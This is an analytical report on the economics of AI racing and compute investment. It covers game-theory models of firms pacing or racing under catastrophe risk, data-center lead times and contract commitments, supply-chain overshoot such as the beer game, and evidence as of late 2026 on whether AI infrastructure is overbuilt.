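In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, firms can choose any speed from 0 to 1 at any moment, so they can pause and start again. A safety threshold, which represents the level of capability that existing safety work can handle, rises at a fixed speed g. A disaster can happen only while the more advanced firm is above the threshold, and if it pauses there, the danger remains until safety work catches up. Racing means moving at full speed, and pacing means rising with the threshold.

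The simplest version has a constant hazard λ above the threshold. A firm's profits again grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's. If both firms race instead of pacing, the growth rate of each firm's profits rises by (1 − g)(α − β). If λ is below that amount, both earn more by racing together than by pacing together, and pacing can't last even if they see everything. If λ is at least (1 − g)·α, a firm already on the threshold has no reason to race ahead, even if its rival would never respond. Between the two values, a firm paces only if it fears that racing would make its rival race too.

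This fear weakens if the rival finds out late. Suppose a new capability stays hidden and earns nothing until the firm deploys it, after a lag L. Each firm paces as long as its rival seems to be pacing, and races once it sees that the rival has cheated. A firm that cheats gains a lead of (1 − g)·L before its rival can respond, and keeps it.

Take α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 0.5, which are illustrative. Pacing forever is worth 1/(r − g(α − β)), or 0.4 of current profits. Cheating is worth

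B(L) = (1 − E)/(1.5 + λ) + E/(2 + λ), where E = e^(−(1.5 + λ)·L)

The first term covers the time before the rival responds, and the second covers the race that follows. Setting B(L) equal to 0.4 gives the longest lag that still sustains pacing:

L = −ln[0.8·(1 − λ)·(2 + λ)]/(1.5 + λ)

At λ = 0.7, for example, the expression in square brackets is 0.648, and L is 0.434/2.2, or about 0.20.

| Hazard (λ) | Longest lag that sustains pacing | Lead gained in secret | Extra profit from that lead |
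|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 10% |
| 0.9 | 0.61 | 0.30 | 36% |
| 1 or more | no limit | – | – |

The last column compares the cheating firm's profits with what it would earn if its rival matched its capability. When the hazard is higher, pacing holds at a longer lag because the cheater needs a bigger lead to make up for the added danger.

The lags are measured in the time a racing firm takes to gain one unit of capability, not in years, and all the rates are per unit of that time. With r at 3, a profit one time unit away is worth only 5% of the same profit today. For a firm that discounts at 10% a year, a time unit therefore lasts 30 years, and a lag of 0.20 is about six years. But α would then mean that a firm's own racing raises its profits by less than 7% a year, which is far too slow for AI.

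To see the size of the effect in years, suppose a year of racing doubles a firm's profits if its rival stands still, and a year of the rival's racing cuts them by about 40%. Suppose also that firms discount future profits at 30% a year and that safety work moves at half of racing speed. (These illustrative values correspond to α = 0.7, β = 0.5, r = 0.3 and g = 0.5.) With no lag, pacing requires a hazard of at least 10% a year. That minimum rises to about 11% with a lag of 2.5 months, which is one guess at how late labs learn of each other's progress, and to about 14% with a lag of ten months.

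Realistic lags therefore matter only if the firms already believe that the danger is close to the minimum. Faster safety work has a larger effect here. If the safety threshold moved at 80% of racing speed, the minimum hazard with no lag would fall from 10% to 4% a year, because the firms would lose less growth by pacing.

Firms may race even when pacing is possible. Joint racing is also an equilibrium at every lag, since a firm that slows down alone does not slow the frontier. Shorter lags make a pacing agreement easier to keep but don't cause the firms to reach one. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for example to an outside evaluator.

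Their model also treats hidden capability as harmless until a firm deploys it. Real labs use unreleased models for coding and research, and an accident could happen during that work. If hidden models were dangerous, secret racing would probably be less attractive, because a cheating firm would face the danger before it earned any extra profit. But the public would be worse off in one respect, because nobody outside the firm would know that the danger had begun.

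### Why late news matters here but not in the linear model

In the linear model, delayed information about a rival can't cause growing swings as long as restraint is stronger than reaction. A lab's restraint in that model comes from its own costs, which it knows immediately and which don't depend on the rival's next move. In Fudenberg and Koh's games, at intermediate levels of risk, a firm holds back because it expects its rival to hold back in return, or to retaliate if the firm doesn't. A delay weakens both expectations, so a firm that would have stopped or paced can end up racing.

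The models also differ on the effect of better intelligence. In a linear runaway, each lab sees its rival's growth sooner and builds faster. In the games, seeing a rival sooner usually makes restraint easier, except in the narrow range of trust where faster news backfires. Richardson's equations better describe labs that watch a rival's data centers in order to match them, while the games better describe labs that would like to slow down and are watching for signs that a rival is slowing too.

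The models' results are more alike for lags of a few months, which have little effect in both the linear example where only information about the rival is delayed and the yearly version of the pacing game. In both, the outcome depends more on how strong restraint is to begin with, whether it comes from costs or from fear of a disaster.

### Unequal rivals and more than two

Both of Fudenberg and Koh's models have two identical firms. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, study unequal states that each choose whether to race toward superintelligence or pause. In their model, racing carries an assumed 15% risk of catastrophe. When the states are nearly level, each fears that the other will win, and both race unless they consider a catastrophe extremely bad. When one is well ahead, it may prefer to pause because it expects to win anyway, while the other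 races because it sees a small chance to overtake a cautious leader. The laggard would keep racing even if it knew the leader had paused, so transparency alone would not solve the problem.

This seems to contradict the lesson that Emery-Xu and colleagues draw from Brazil and Argentina, which were far behind and didn't race. Hostility may explain the difference. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, find that if rivals are only moderately hostile, the laggard doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up. Emery-Xu and colleagues summarize that research as finding that a wider gap lowers risk when hostility is low and raises it when hostility is high. A gap of several months between American and Chinese labs could therefore make the race safer or more dangerous, depending on how each government views losing.

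Stopping together is harder with more firms. Fudenberg and Koh argue that their ceiling still holds with several firms if every firm sees each stop immediately, since each firm that stops leaves a smaller group facing the same decision. They don't extend the argument to delayed news. If four rivals each learn of a stop after an independent random delay, the last one learns of it after about 2.1 times the average delay, and any one of them can keep the frontier moving until then.

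In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, extra teams raise the risk when all capabilities are public but can lower it when each team knows only its own. With e = 0.5 and μ = 4, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 12% to 27% with public capabilities and lowers it from 4.7% to 4.0% with private ones. The risk falls slightly with private capabilities because five teams are less likely than two to all be weak.

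Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find a critical market size above which firms race to artificial general intelligence (AGI) even though they expect to lose from achieving it. In their model, giving each firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but whether this raises or lowers the risk depends on whether the market is above or below that size. A two-firm model might not show this reversal.

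### Does a shared disaster restrain anyone?

In the games so far, a greater danger gives firms more reason to hold back, but *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) argues that a shared disaster may not restrain anyone. In an invented example, the first firm to deploy AGI has a 20% chance of causing a disaster that costs each side 100. Otherwise it gains 10 and its rival gains nothing. The first to deploy therefore expects to lose 12, and its rival expects to lose 20. Both would be better off if neither deployed, but if one of them is going to, each would rather be first. The advantage of going first is 8 however large the disaster is, because both sides suffer it equally.

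Tan's conclusion assumes that the rival will deploy anyway and that coming second is worth almost nothing. Neither assumption fits today's market very well, since several labs earn money at once and the lead keeps changing hands. But executives and officials will act on what they believe about the end of the race. A government that expects the first AGI to give its owner lasting control may see no benefit in waiting, even if it fully accepts the danger. Tan expects that even a serious accident would not deter competitors in such a race.

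The main version of *Racing to Ruin* assumes that the danger ends when development does, which fits an accident during training better than a dangerous model that remains in use. Fudenberg and Koh also briefly consider a hazard that persists after both firms stop. In that case, only increases in the hazard give a firm a reason to stop. It faces the existing danger whether or not it stops, so even a severe hazard doesn't restrain it if the hazard is constant.

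A higher level of danger can even prolong such a race. Suppose further progress raises the hazard by 0.05 per unit of capability, and the discount rate is 0.1. A firm facing a hazard of 0.1 stops once its profits would grow by less than 25% per unit. A firm facing a hazard of 0.4 continues until that growth falls below 10%, because it expects to lose its future profits soon anyway.

The firms in both of Fudenberg and Koh's models care only about their profits. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* notes that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also counted the harm to everyone else. It is hard for outsiders, including rival labs, to tell how much a real lab counts that harm.

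### When nobody agrees on the risk

All these results assume that the rivals know the hazard and agree on it. Labs neither know it nor agree on it, and disagreement alone can prevent pacing. In the yearly example, a firm that put the hazard at 8% would race whatever its rival did, even if the rival put it at 30%. The firms would need shared evidence about the hazard, which faster news of each other's progress would not provide.

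People may also respond less to the size of a risk than the models assume, as the players did in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment. But a lab with a safety team would presumably study the risk more carefully than online participants playing for small sums.

Careful study doesn't always resolve doubts about a risk either. During the Manhattan Project, Edward Teller feared that a nuclear reaction could ignite the atmosphere, and privately urged the government to delay for more calculations. Emery-Xu and colleagues recount that the calculations made this look improbable, but that Teller and others stayed worried until after the Trinity test in 1945. The government went ahead while its scientists still had doubts, partly because it didn't know how far Germany's program had got.

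Roussel and colleagues find that states are more willing to pause when they aren't sure superintelligence is achievable, because racing might bring the danger without the prize. If so, each impressive release could make states less willing to pause by making superintelligence look more achievable, unless it also makes the danger look more real.

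## Data-center commitments: ordering compute years ahead

A company that decides today to build a large AI data center from scratch will probably wait at least three years to switch it on, mostly because electricity is hard to get. Release intervals and observation lags usually last weeks or months, so this commitment lag could cause the most investment overshoot. The amount of overshoot depends on what builders can cancel and how well they allow for each other's orders.

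### From decision to operation

Suppose a company decides in December 2026 to build a one-gigawatt campus, which would use about as much electricity as a large nuclear reactor produces. A gigawatt of computing capacity can cost tens of billions of dollars (Bryant, 2026, *The AI giants are facing a severe case of financial indigestion*).

The company first needs land and permits. It may find land within months, but local opposition, construction moratoria and slow permitting hold up many projects. At Project Jupiter, a New Mexico data center that Oracle has agreed to rent, the problem is getting permission for a natural-gas pipeline.

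Power can also take years to secure. In 2024 Dominion Energy, the utility that serves the world's largest cluster of data centers in northern Virginia, warned that the biggest new sites there could wait up to seven years for a grid connection. Many developers therefore plan to burn gas on site, but gas turbines also have long lead times. Penrod (2026) reported in *Siemens’ gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing* that Siemens Energy's were three years or more in August. GE Vernova was already taking reservations for 2031, Martucci (2026) reported in *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*. EconoTimes' *Data Center Developers Seek Used Turbines as Orders Outstrip Capacity* (2026) cites a lead-time estimate of six years from the consultancy Wood Mackenzie, which puts the world's manufacturing capacity at 60 to 70 gigawatts. If that is a yearly figure, Siemens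 Energy's and GE Vernova's backlogs alone equal nearly three years of global production.

Whatever its source of power, the site needs large transformers to change the voltage. Wood Mackenzie put the average wait for these at 128 weeks in the second quarter of 2025. Siemens Energy plans to raise its transformer production 50% by 2030, which is too late to help this campus much.

Construction takes roughly one to two years and can overlap with the wait for power. In 2024 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, got its first Memphis site running in 122 days, but it started with an empty factory and brought in mobile gas turbines.

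Data-center builders buy chips last. Bryant reports that Amazon typically buys servers and network equipment "a few months" before a data center opens. The Semiconductor Industry Association, a US trade group, has estimated that making and packaging an advanced chip takes up to 26 weeks. Buyers wait longer when production lines are full, and by October 2025 the memory maker SK Hynix had sold its entire output for 2026.

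| Step | Approximate wait | Year of estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Land and permits | Months, or years if residents or regulators object | – |
| Grid connection | Up to 7 years in northern Virginia | 2024 |
| New gas turbines | 3 to 6 years | 2026 |
| Large transformers | 2.5 years | 2025 |
| Construction | 1 to 2 years | – |
| Making and packaging chips | Up to 6 months, plus any queue | 2021 |

Most of these steps can happen at the same time, so the longest one largely determines the total time. If the campus needs four years to get power, the company gains nothing by finishing the buildings six months early. If the company finds used turbines within a year, transformers become the bottleneck and the total falls to about two and a half years. The two-year lag in this report's earlier examples fits a site that has already secured power but is optimistic for other sites.

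Chips have a much shorter lead time than the site and cost more. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in August 2025 that a gigawatt of data-center capacity costs $50 to $60 billion, of which about $35 billion goes to Nvidia. A company could in principle delay more than half of its spending until shortly before a data center opens, if it trusted suppliers to have chips available.

Companies that reserve chips early take the opposite risk. Morgan Stanley analysts, whom Bryant quotes, wrote that "there are more semiconductors being built than there are places to put them". They expect that through 2028, US developers will have about a third less electricity than those chips would need. BloombergNEF, a research firm, points out that data-center owners could replace older chips with newer ones that do more computing with the same power. This avoids the wait for a new site, so a lab's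 compute can sometimes grow much faster than its construction schedule implies.

### Who bears the loss

An AI model's customers have usually committed the least. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time, while the company remains bound to its cloud providers. A fall in demand would therefore squeeze Anthropic's margins.

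Some of Anthropic's contracts are take-or-pay, meaning that it owes the money whether or not it uses the capacity. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, puts the minimum payments at about $276 billion, of which Google is due roughly $121 billion, Amazon $110 billion and Microsoft $45 billion. Anthropic pays only as these companies deliver the capacity, so it is protected if they are late, but it would still owe the money for delivered capacity if its customers left.

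The cloud companies in turn sign long leases with the owners of data centers. The Chinese financial site 中财网 (CFi), in *Giants Carry a Trillion-Dollar Lease Burden in the AI Data-Center Boom* (2026), put the future lease payments of Microsoft, Meta, Oracle, Amazon and Alphabet at about $1.09 trillion in August. Most of these leases hadn't started yet, so the companies' balance sheets showed only $285 billion in lease liabilities.

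Oracle had committed $260 billion of this to leases that last 15 to 19 years and start between its 2027 and 2029 financial years. It has warned that the leases may not match its customers' contracts. If a customer left after five years, for example, Oracle would still owe 10 to 14 years of rent.

Who loses money therefore depends on what goes wrong. If demand falls, a lab with a take-or-pay contract loses money first. Its cloud provider loses money later, if the lab fails or doesn't renew, and the landlord and its lenders lose money only if the cloud provider also stops paying.

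If construction is late, the builder can bear more of the loss. Nscale, a London startup, has a $44.6 billion contract to supply Anthropic with compute. Nscale gets only limited relief for supply-chain delays, and Anthropic may be able to end the contract "without liability" if Nscale misses its delivery dates.

A tenant can't always get out of its commitments so easily. At Project Jupiter, Oracle issued a force majeure notice, which claims relief because of events outside its control. Bryant writes that Oracle may be able to defer rent but still appears to owe some payments to the project's financiers.

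A tenant may also be able to rent out spare capacity, if its contract allows it. Subletting is attractive in 2026, when SpaceX is charging what Bryant calls astronomical rates for computing capacity. It would earn far less in a glut, because many other tenants would be trying to do the same.

These contracts delay restraint by roughly the commitment lag. For a new site, that lag is probably longer than 2.1 years, the delay at which total compute began to swing more and more widely in the earlier illustrative example.

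### How much companies have committed

By the end of October 2026, the same five companies had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending, according to a Bloomberg count cited in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (Stanciuc, 2026). Alphabet had committed more than $1 trillion, nearly eight times as much as a year earlier, and Meta more than $800 billion. The total consisted of $1.3 trillion in future leases and $1.9 trillion in other orders.

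The $3 trillion covers many years of spending, and some of the leases run for 30 years. If all the leases ran for 15 to 19 years, as Oracle's do, they would cost roughly $70 to $85 billion a year. The total also includes orders unrelated to data centers, such as Meta's consumer hardware and content licenses at Alphabet and Amazon. ITHome reports that the total excludes existing leases and debt, and that Microsoft's figures for purchases and construction date from June.

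A similar count in July came to about $2.4 trillion but excluded Oracle, so the commitments have grown more slowly than the two totals suggest, though still very fast.

Anthropic is much smaller than these companies but has committed far more relative to its size. In its November 2 filing, it disclosed $895.4 billion of commitments, some running to 2045. Conditions or termination rights apply to $213.8 billion of this, about 24%, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026). Part of the money will pay for capacity at Google, Amazon and Microsoft, so adding Anthropic's total to Bloomberg's would count some data centers twice.

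The filing put Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter at $17 billion, or $68 billion a year at that rate. The payments are spread over almost two decades, so it is misleading to say that the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that an amendment eight days after the filing raised the total to $900.9 billion and gave a payment schedule. Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the 12 months from the end of September and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, an average of about $106 billion a year.

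If Anthropic's revenue stopped growing, the first year's payments alone would exceed it. But revenue grew by about 47% in the third quarter, and one more quarter like that would bring it to $100 billion a year. Anthropic is therefore betting that growth will continue, though it doesn't need the recent pace to last long.

Executives have said openly that they would rather build too much than too little. Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, told investors in July 2024 that "the risk of under-investing is dramatically greater than the risk of over-investing". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said in September 2025 that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be "very unfortunate", but that he thought the risk of spending too little was higher. Under the percentile planning rule, anyone who believes this should expect to overbuild more often than not.

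Both men spoke for companies that earned enormous profits from advertising. By October 2026 Alphabet and Meta were spending more cash than they brought in, but Susan Li, Meta's chief financial officer, told analysts that the company expected to "continue investing aggressively". Oracle, whose free cash flow turned negative before theirs did, plans to use supplier financing and customer prepayments to reduce its upfront spending on projects, which moves some of the risk to its suppliers and customers.

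### Forgetting what is on order

A firm can overbuild by mistake as well as by choice. Suppose it has 100 units of capacity and decides it needs 200. Delivery takes two years, and nothing wears out. The table shows three ordering rules with illustrative numbers.

| Year | Half the gap, ignoring the pipeline: running | New order | Half the gap, counting the pipeline: running | New order | Whole gap, ignoring the pipeline: running | New order |
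|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50 | 100 | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 100 | 50 | 100 | 25 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 150 | 25 | 150 | 12.5 | 200 | 0 |
| 3 | 200 | 0 | 175 | 6.3 | 300 | 0 |
| 4 | 225 | 0 | 187.5 | 3.1 | 300 | 0 |

A firm that ignores its pipeline orders 50 units twice, because the first order hasn't arrived after a year and the gap looks the same. It reaches its target of 200 in year 3 and stops ordering, but another 25 units arrive in year 4. If the firm counted its pipeline, it would see only half the original gap in year 1, order 25 units, and approach 200 from below. Ordering the whole gap while ignoring the pipeline is the worst of the three rules, and leaves the firm with 300 units.

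Ordering cautiously reduces the damage but isn't necessary. A firm that counts the compute it has ordered but not yet received can order the whole shortfall at once, order nothing the next year, and have exactly 200 in year 2.

Ignoring the pipeline causes more overshoot when delivery is slow. A firm that did so and ordered half the gap each year wouldn't overshoot at all if delivery took one year. It would end at 275 if delivery took three years, and at 425 if it took six, which is Wood Mackenzie's lead time for turbines.

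### The beer game

*Modeling Managerial Behavior* (Sterman 1987; published in *Management Science* in 1989) measured how strongly people respond to what they have on order. Participants played the "beer game", in which four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week, every player fills orders from the next business down the chain and places an order with the next one up. Orders and shipments both take time, so beer arrives at least three or four weeks after a player orders it.

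Players aimed to minimize their team's total cost. Each week, a case of beer in stock cost $0.50 and a case that a player owed but couldn't deliver cost $1. Players weren't supposed to talk to each other, and only the retailer saw what customers bought. Customers bought four cases a week at first and eight from week 5 on, so a perfectly informed team would have had to adjust only once.

Orders swung wildly as players fell behind, ordered more and more, and then received far too much. Factory orders rose from 4 cases a week to an average peak of 32, although customer demand had risen by only 4 cases a week. The average team's costs were ten times those of a computer simulation that used a simple ordering rule with well-chosen settings.

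The rule was:

order = expected demand + f·(target − stock − w·pipeline)

Here f is the fraction of the gap that a player tries to close each week, and w is the weight the player gives to orders in transit, from 0 (ignoring them until they arrive) to 1 (counting them fully). The best settings were f = 1 and w = 1, so players could safely have corrected the whole gap at once if they had fully counted the orders in transit.

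Sterman estimated w for each of 44 players, and the average was 0.34. Only five players gave their pipeline more than two-thirds of its proper weight. One factory manager with a weight of zero ordered about two-thirds of the same shortage three weeks in a row and ended up with 69 cases in stock. With a weight of 0.34, a firm in the data-center example would end up with about 211 units if it ordered half the gap each year, and 266 if it ordered the whole gap.

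Sterman discarded games with serious bookkeeping errors, which left 44 players from 11 of the 48 games. The discarded games tended to be slightly more extreme, so the true average performance was probably a little worse. The fitted rule explained 71% of the variation in orders on average, which is good for such a simple formula.

After the game, most players thought customer demand had risen and then collapsed, and some didn't believe the real figures. They wanted better forecasts, though their own orders had caused the swings. An industry could misread an AI boom in the same way if many companies ran short of compute at once and it took their surge of orders as evidence of what users want.

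Knowing more about demand doesn't eliminate the bullwhip effect, in which orders vary more at each step up the supply chain. In *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, Croson and Donohue (2006) found that the effect persisted even when all players were told how likely each level of demand was.

The AI supply chain has a similar structure. Users pay labs, labs rent from cloud companies, and cloud companies order chips and power equipment from manufacturers, which must decide whether to build more factories. Penrod (2026) reports in *Elevated demand for gas turbines could persist through 2035* that Siemens Energy's executives think high demand could last that long. Their forecast also relies on orders from many other industries. But a turbine maker is several steps removed from chatbot users, and a small change in use could become a much larger change in its orders.

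### Overlooking rivals' orders

Large companies keep better records than the beer-game players, and Sterman considered it "not credible" that managers forget what they have ordered. He thought the problem was that an industry's pipeline is spread among competitors who know little about each other's plans, and gave commercial construction and electronic components as examples.

Suppose customers need 200 units in total, and two firms run 50 each. Each firm counts all the units running and its own orders, but not its rival's orders. Every year it orders half the gap it sees, expecting to serve half the market. In the first year the firms order 50 each, which would bring the total to exactly 200. A year later none of these units have arrived, and each firm still sees a gap of 50, so each orders another 25. The total reaches 250, a larger overshoot than the 225 of the single firm that forgot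 its own orders.

In another illustrative example, also with a two-year delivery time, five firms that each order a fifth of the gap would end at a combined 280. With more firms, the total approaches 300, because each firm's own orders become too small a part of the pipeline for it to notice that enough is already on order. If all the firms could see each other's orders, they would stop at 200.

The best evidence that real companies make this mistake comes from shipping, where a new vessel takes two to four years to arrive. *Waves in Ship Prices and Investment* (Greenwood and Hanson, 2015) studied ships that carry dry bulk cargo such as grain and coal. When ships were earning a lot, companies paid high prices for used ships and ordered many new ones, and their later returns were low. In the model that Greenwood and Hanson fitted to these data, companies expect a surge in demand to last too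 long and partly neglect how much their competitors will build in response. Modest errors of both kinds were enough to cause large price swings.

Shipping companies could have checked how many ships were on order, because brokers publish the figures. Competition neglect, as Greenwood and Hanson call it, is therefore a failure to use available information as well as a lack of information. *A Behavioral Foundation for the Investment Wedge* (L'Huillier, Lopez and Singh, 2025) cites former Disney studio chairman Joe Roth's explanation of why so many big films open on the same weekend. He said that each studio thinks about its own story and marketing departments and forgets that the others are doing the same.

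L’Huillier and colleagues put the same error into a model of a whole economy. A firm's estimate of total investment is

expected investment = m·(actual investment) + (1 − m)·(normal investment)

where m is how much attention it pays to competitors. They set m at 0.1. If normal investment is 10 and every firm's response to good news raises it to 30, each firm expects only 12. Firms then invest too much, find that returns are disappointing, and invest too little for a while. L’Huillier and colleagues chose 0.1 because it makes the model's stock returns realistic, so it is not a direct measurement of what managers believe.

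Greenwood and Hanson's finding may not hold even across shipping. *An analysis of irrational behaviour in container shipping*, a master's thesis, found that investors in container ships also overestimated how long high earnings would last, but found no statistically significant sign of competition neglect. This is only weak evidence against Greenwood and Hanson, because a smaller or noisier dataset could produce the same result even if competition neglect were present.

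The shipping result probably applies better to cloud companies than to AI labs. A rival's new data center can lower what every company can charge for computing, just as a rival's new ship lowers freight rates, and companies that overlook rivals' construction build too much. But a lab that wants the best model may respond to a rival's new data center by building a larger one, as in Richardson's equations. That lab would build less if it overlooked the rival's orders. Both effects could apply to Google, which sells computing and trains its own models.

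Rivals' announcements are also a poor guide to what they will build. According to Bryant, half of the large data-center projects that companies announced for 2026 had not broken ground by October, and first-time builders account for almost half of the planned US capacity. SB Energy, which has contracts for 8.8 gigawatts, had no data center in operation. Executives will overestimate the competition if they treat such plans as certain and underestimate it if they dismiss them all. Professional analysts' estimates of how much computing power the industry will build in the next few years vary widely.

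### Duplicate and inflated orders

Forss (2026) argues in *The AI infrastructure paradox* that announced demand is a poor guide to durable investment. A developer who wants one site may ask several utilities for power and build wherever the connection comes first. The other requests stay in the queue and look like demand, even though nobody intends to use that power.

A shortage also gives buyers a reason to ask for more than they need. Suppose a supplier can fill only 60% of its orders and cuts every buyer's order in the same proportion. A buyer who needs 60 machines will ask for 100. If everyone does this, orders rise by two-thirds and the supplier can fill only 36% of them, so buyers have a reason to inflate their next orders even more. When the shortage ends, the extra orders disappear.

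This happened to Cisco, which makes network equipment, at the end of the dot-com boom. Customers facing long waits had ordered the same equipment from more than one supplier. When demand fell in 2001, Cisco wrote off more than $2 billion of inventory.

The obvious remedy for duplicate requests is to charge for them. The utility AEP Ohio had requests for about 30 gigawatts of data-center connections before it began requiring large new sites to pay, for up to 12 years, for at least 85% of the power they requested, even if they used less. Requests fell to about 13 gigawatts in 2025. Some of the withdrawn projects may have been real but unable to afford the terms, so the drop isn't an exact count of duplicates.

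Take-or-pay terms thus make the pipeline a better guide to what companies will build, but they also make orders harder to cancel. Utilities and chip makers benefit from both effects. For the industry as a whole, the terms reduce the risk of false orders but increase the risk that buyers will be stuck with genuine orders they later regret.

The share of duplicate orders probably differs between chips, turbines and grid connections, and nobody has measured it well across the AI industry. Adding up every announced project would overstate how much compute will be running in 2029. Commitments in company filings are much more reliable because companies usually have to pay to break them.

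### Why excess clears slowly

Even in a glut, data-center owners have little reason to switch machines off. If, for example, a chip costs $3 an hour to own and run, of which $0.50 is electricity and other running costs, its owner will keep using it at any hourly price above $0.50. Prices can therefore fall far below the level that would justify a new data center while most existing capacity stays in use.

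Ageing removes most of the excess capacity, and chips age much faster than buildings. If a fifth of its chips retire each year, the firm that ended with 300 units and wanted 200 will clear its excess chips in a little under two years. If its buildings and power connections retire at 3% a year, their excess will last about 13 years.

Growth can remove the excess faster. If the firm's needs grew by 20% a year, it would need all 300 units in a little over two years, even if it retired none of them. For a company whose needs are still growing quickly, an overshoot may amount to having built too early. That mistake is expensive for a company with large debts, because it must keep paying interest while it waits for demand to catch up.

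A firm that orders nothing until its excess compute is gone can then fall short while it waits for new machines, as in the earlier example of oscillation. It would do better to order replacements while still above its target, but that is hard to explain to investors who have just watched it overbuild.

Cancellation is the main way to avoid overshoot, and it works best early. Sterman notes that in extreme cases cancellations can exceed new orders, as they did in the American nuclear power industry in the 1970s. A developer that hasn't broken ground can usually cancel for much less than the cost of the site, and a company that buys its servers a few months ahead can leave a finished building partly empty. Shortages of power and equipment lengthen the commitment lag, but they also give some builders more time to cancel, as long as they haven't signed contracts that make them pay anyway.

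## Whether AI compute investment is overshooting

As of December 2026, AI companies do not have too much compute running, but they may have too much on order. Renters are paying more for chips than they did in the spring, and cloud companies are selling capacity before it is built. But builders plan to open more capacity in 2027 than in any earlier year, and nobody knows whether demand will grow fast enough to fill it.

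Whether AI compute investment is overshooting depends as much on capacity in the pipeline as on capacity already running. Several kinds of evidence bear on this, but each can mislead.

| Evidence | What a glut would look like | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Chip rental prices | Rents fall for new and old chips alike | Better chips can push down rents for old ones even in a shortage |
| Utilization | Installed chips sit idle for lack of customers | Chips also sit idle when a site has no power |
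| Cancelled or delayed projects | Builders can't find tenants | Local opposition also stops projects, which reduces future supply |
| Revenue per unit of capacity | Revenue grows more slowly than running capacity | Current spending pays for capacity that isn't earning yet |
| Resale values | Used chips lose value faster than their age explains | Few owners sell during a shortage |
| Financing terms | Lenders avoid even projects with signed tenants | Interest rates can rise for reasons unrelated to AI |

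In late 2026, compute rents point to a current shortage, while financing terms suggest that lenders expect trouble several years ahead. Both could be right, since they concern different periods.

### How a shortage turns into a glut

A shortage of compute can turn into a glut even while AI use keeps growing, if demand grows more slowly than builders planned. Suppose, for illustration, that customers want 100 units of compute and only 80 are running. Builders expect demand to grow 50% a year, so they order enough to have 225 units in two years. If demand grows only 30% a year, it reaches 169 units, and a quarter of the capacity has no customer at a price that covers its cost. At 20% growth, that share rises to more than a third.

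SiliconANGLE's *Forecasting the AI bubble* (2026) argues that bottlenecks in memory, chip packaging and power delay evidence of whether companies have overbuilt. These shortages also make overbuilding more likely, because high prices encourage new orders during the delay.

Morgan Stanley's forecast of a growing data-center shortage depends on rapid growth in demand. *What to Do About the Coming Glut of AI Data Centers* (MacCarthy, 2026) cites the bank's estimate that global demand will be about 56 gigawatts in 2027, when 51 gigawatts of new facilities will open. In 2028, the bank expects demand of 86 gigawatts and only 68 gigawatts of new supply, which means demand rises by 54% in a year. If demand rose by 20% instead, to 67 gigawatts, the new supply in 2028 would cover it, apart from any shortage left over from 2027.

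Supply is uncertain too. *Datacenters 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026) counts 60 gigawatts under construction and forecasts that about 50 will open in 2027. The investor Brad Gerstner guessed 25. In response, the paper forecasts over 24 gigawatts that year from just 40 campuses, most of them more than half finished. Gerstner's guess therefore looks too low unless nearly every other site is delayed.

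### Signs of overshoot

MacCarthy accepts that data centers are scarce today but expects companies to build more than customers need, as happened with railroads and early internet networks. He thinks the resulting contraction could be large enough to damage the whole economy, and that the US government has no good tools to prevent it.

A forecast from the research firm Gartner supports the view that investment is overshooting. Gartner expects AI providers to spend $7 trillion on infrastructure through 2030 and earn at most $3.6 trillion in related revenue over the same period (Mills, 2026, *Banks are pulling back as AI's massive debt pile disconnects*).

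That comparison makes the spending look worse than it is, because equipment bought in 2030 will have earned very little by the end of that year. Suppose a company spends 100 a year for five years, and each year's purchase earns 25 a year after running costs, for five years starting the following year. By the end of the fifth year the company has spent 500 and taken in 250, which is close to Gartner's ratio, even though every 100 it spends eventually brings in 125.

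*AI's financial engineering could turn a tech bust into a credit crisis* (Schmedders, 2026) cites another Gartner figure that is harder to dismiss, a $4.9 trillion gap through 2030 between projected AI revenue and what data-center owners need to cover their costs and earn a decent return. The revenue forecast is the weak point in this estimate. Anthropic earned $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.1 billion a year earlier. A forecaster who missed growth like that would see a gap where there was none, and one who assumed it would continue would miss a real gap.

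In January, *Financing the AI boom* (2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), judged the risks to financial stability moderate, but by autumn lenders had become more cautious. Mills cites Financial Times figures showing that AI companies and projects issued $23 billion of debt worldwide in September, down from $113 billion in June. JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, confirmed that his bank was tightening credit. About $18 billion of bank loans for an Oracle campus became stressed.

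Yields on one bond from CoreWeave, which rents AI chips to companies such as Microsoft and Meta, rose above 15% in the autumn. *The $10 Trillion AI Build Meets Its Bankers* (Parekh, 2026) cites a New York Times report that bond investors were pricing in a more than 60% chance of CoreWeave missing its obligations. CoreWeave called the market moves irrational.

The fall in borrowing between June and September may exaggerate the change, because monthly figures are noisy. Schmedders mentions that "gargantuan new debt issuance" pushed bond prices down later in the autumn, so the fall apparently didn't last.

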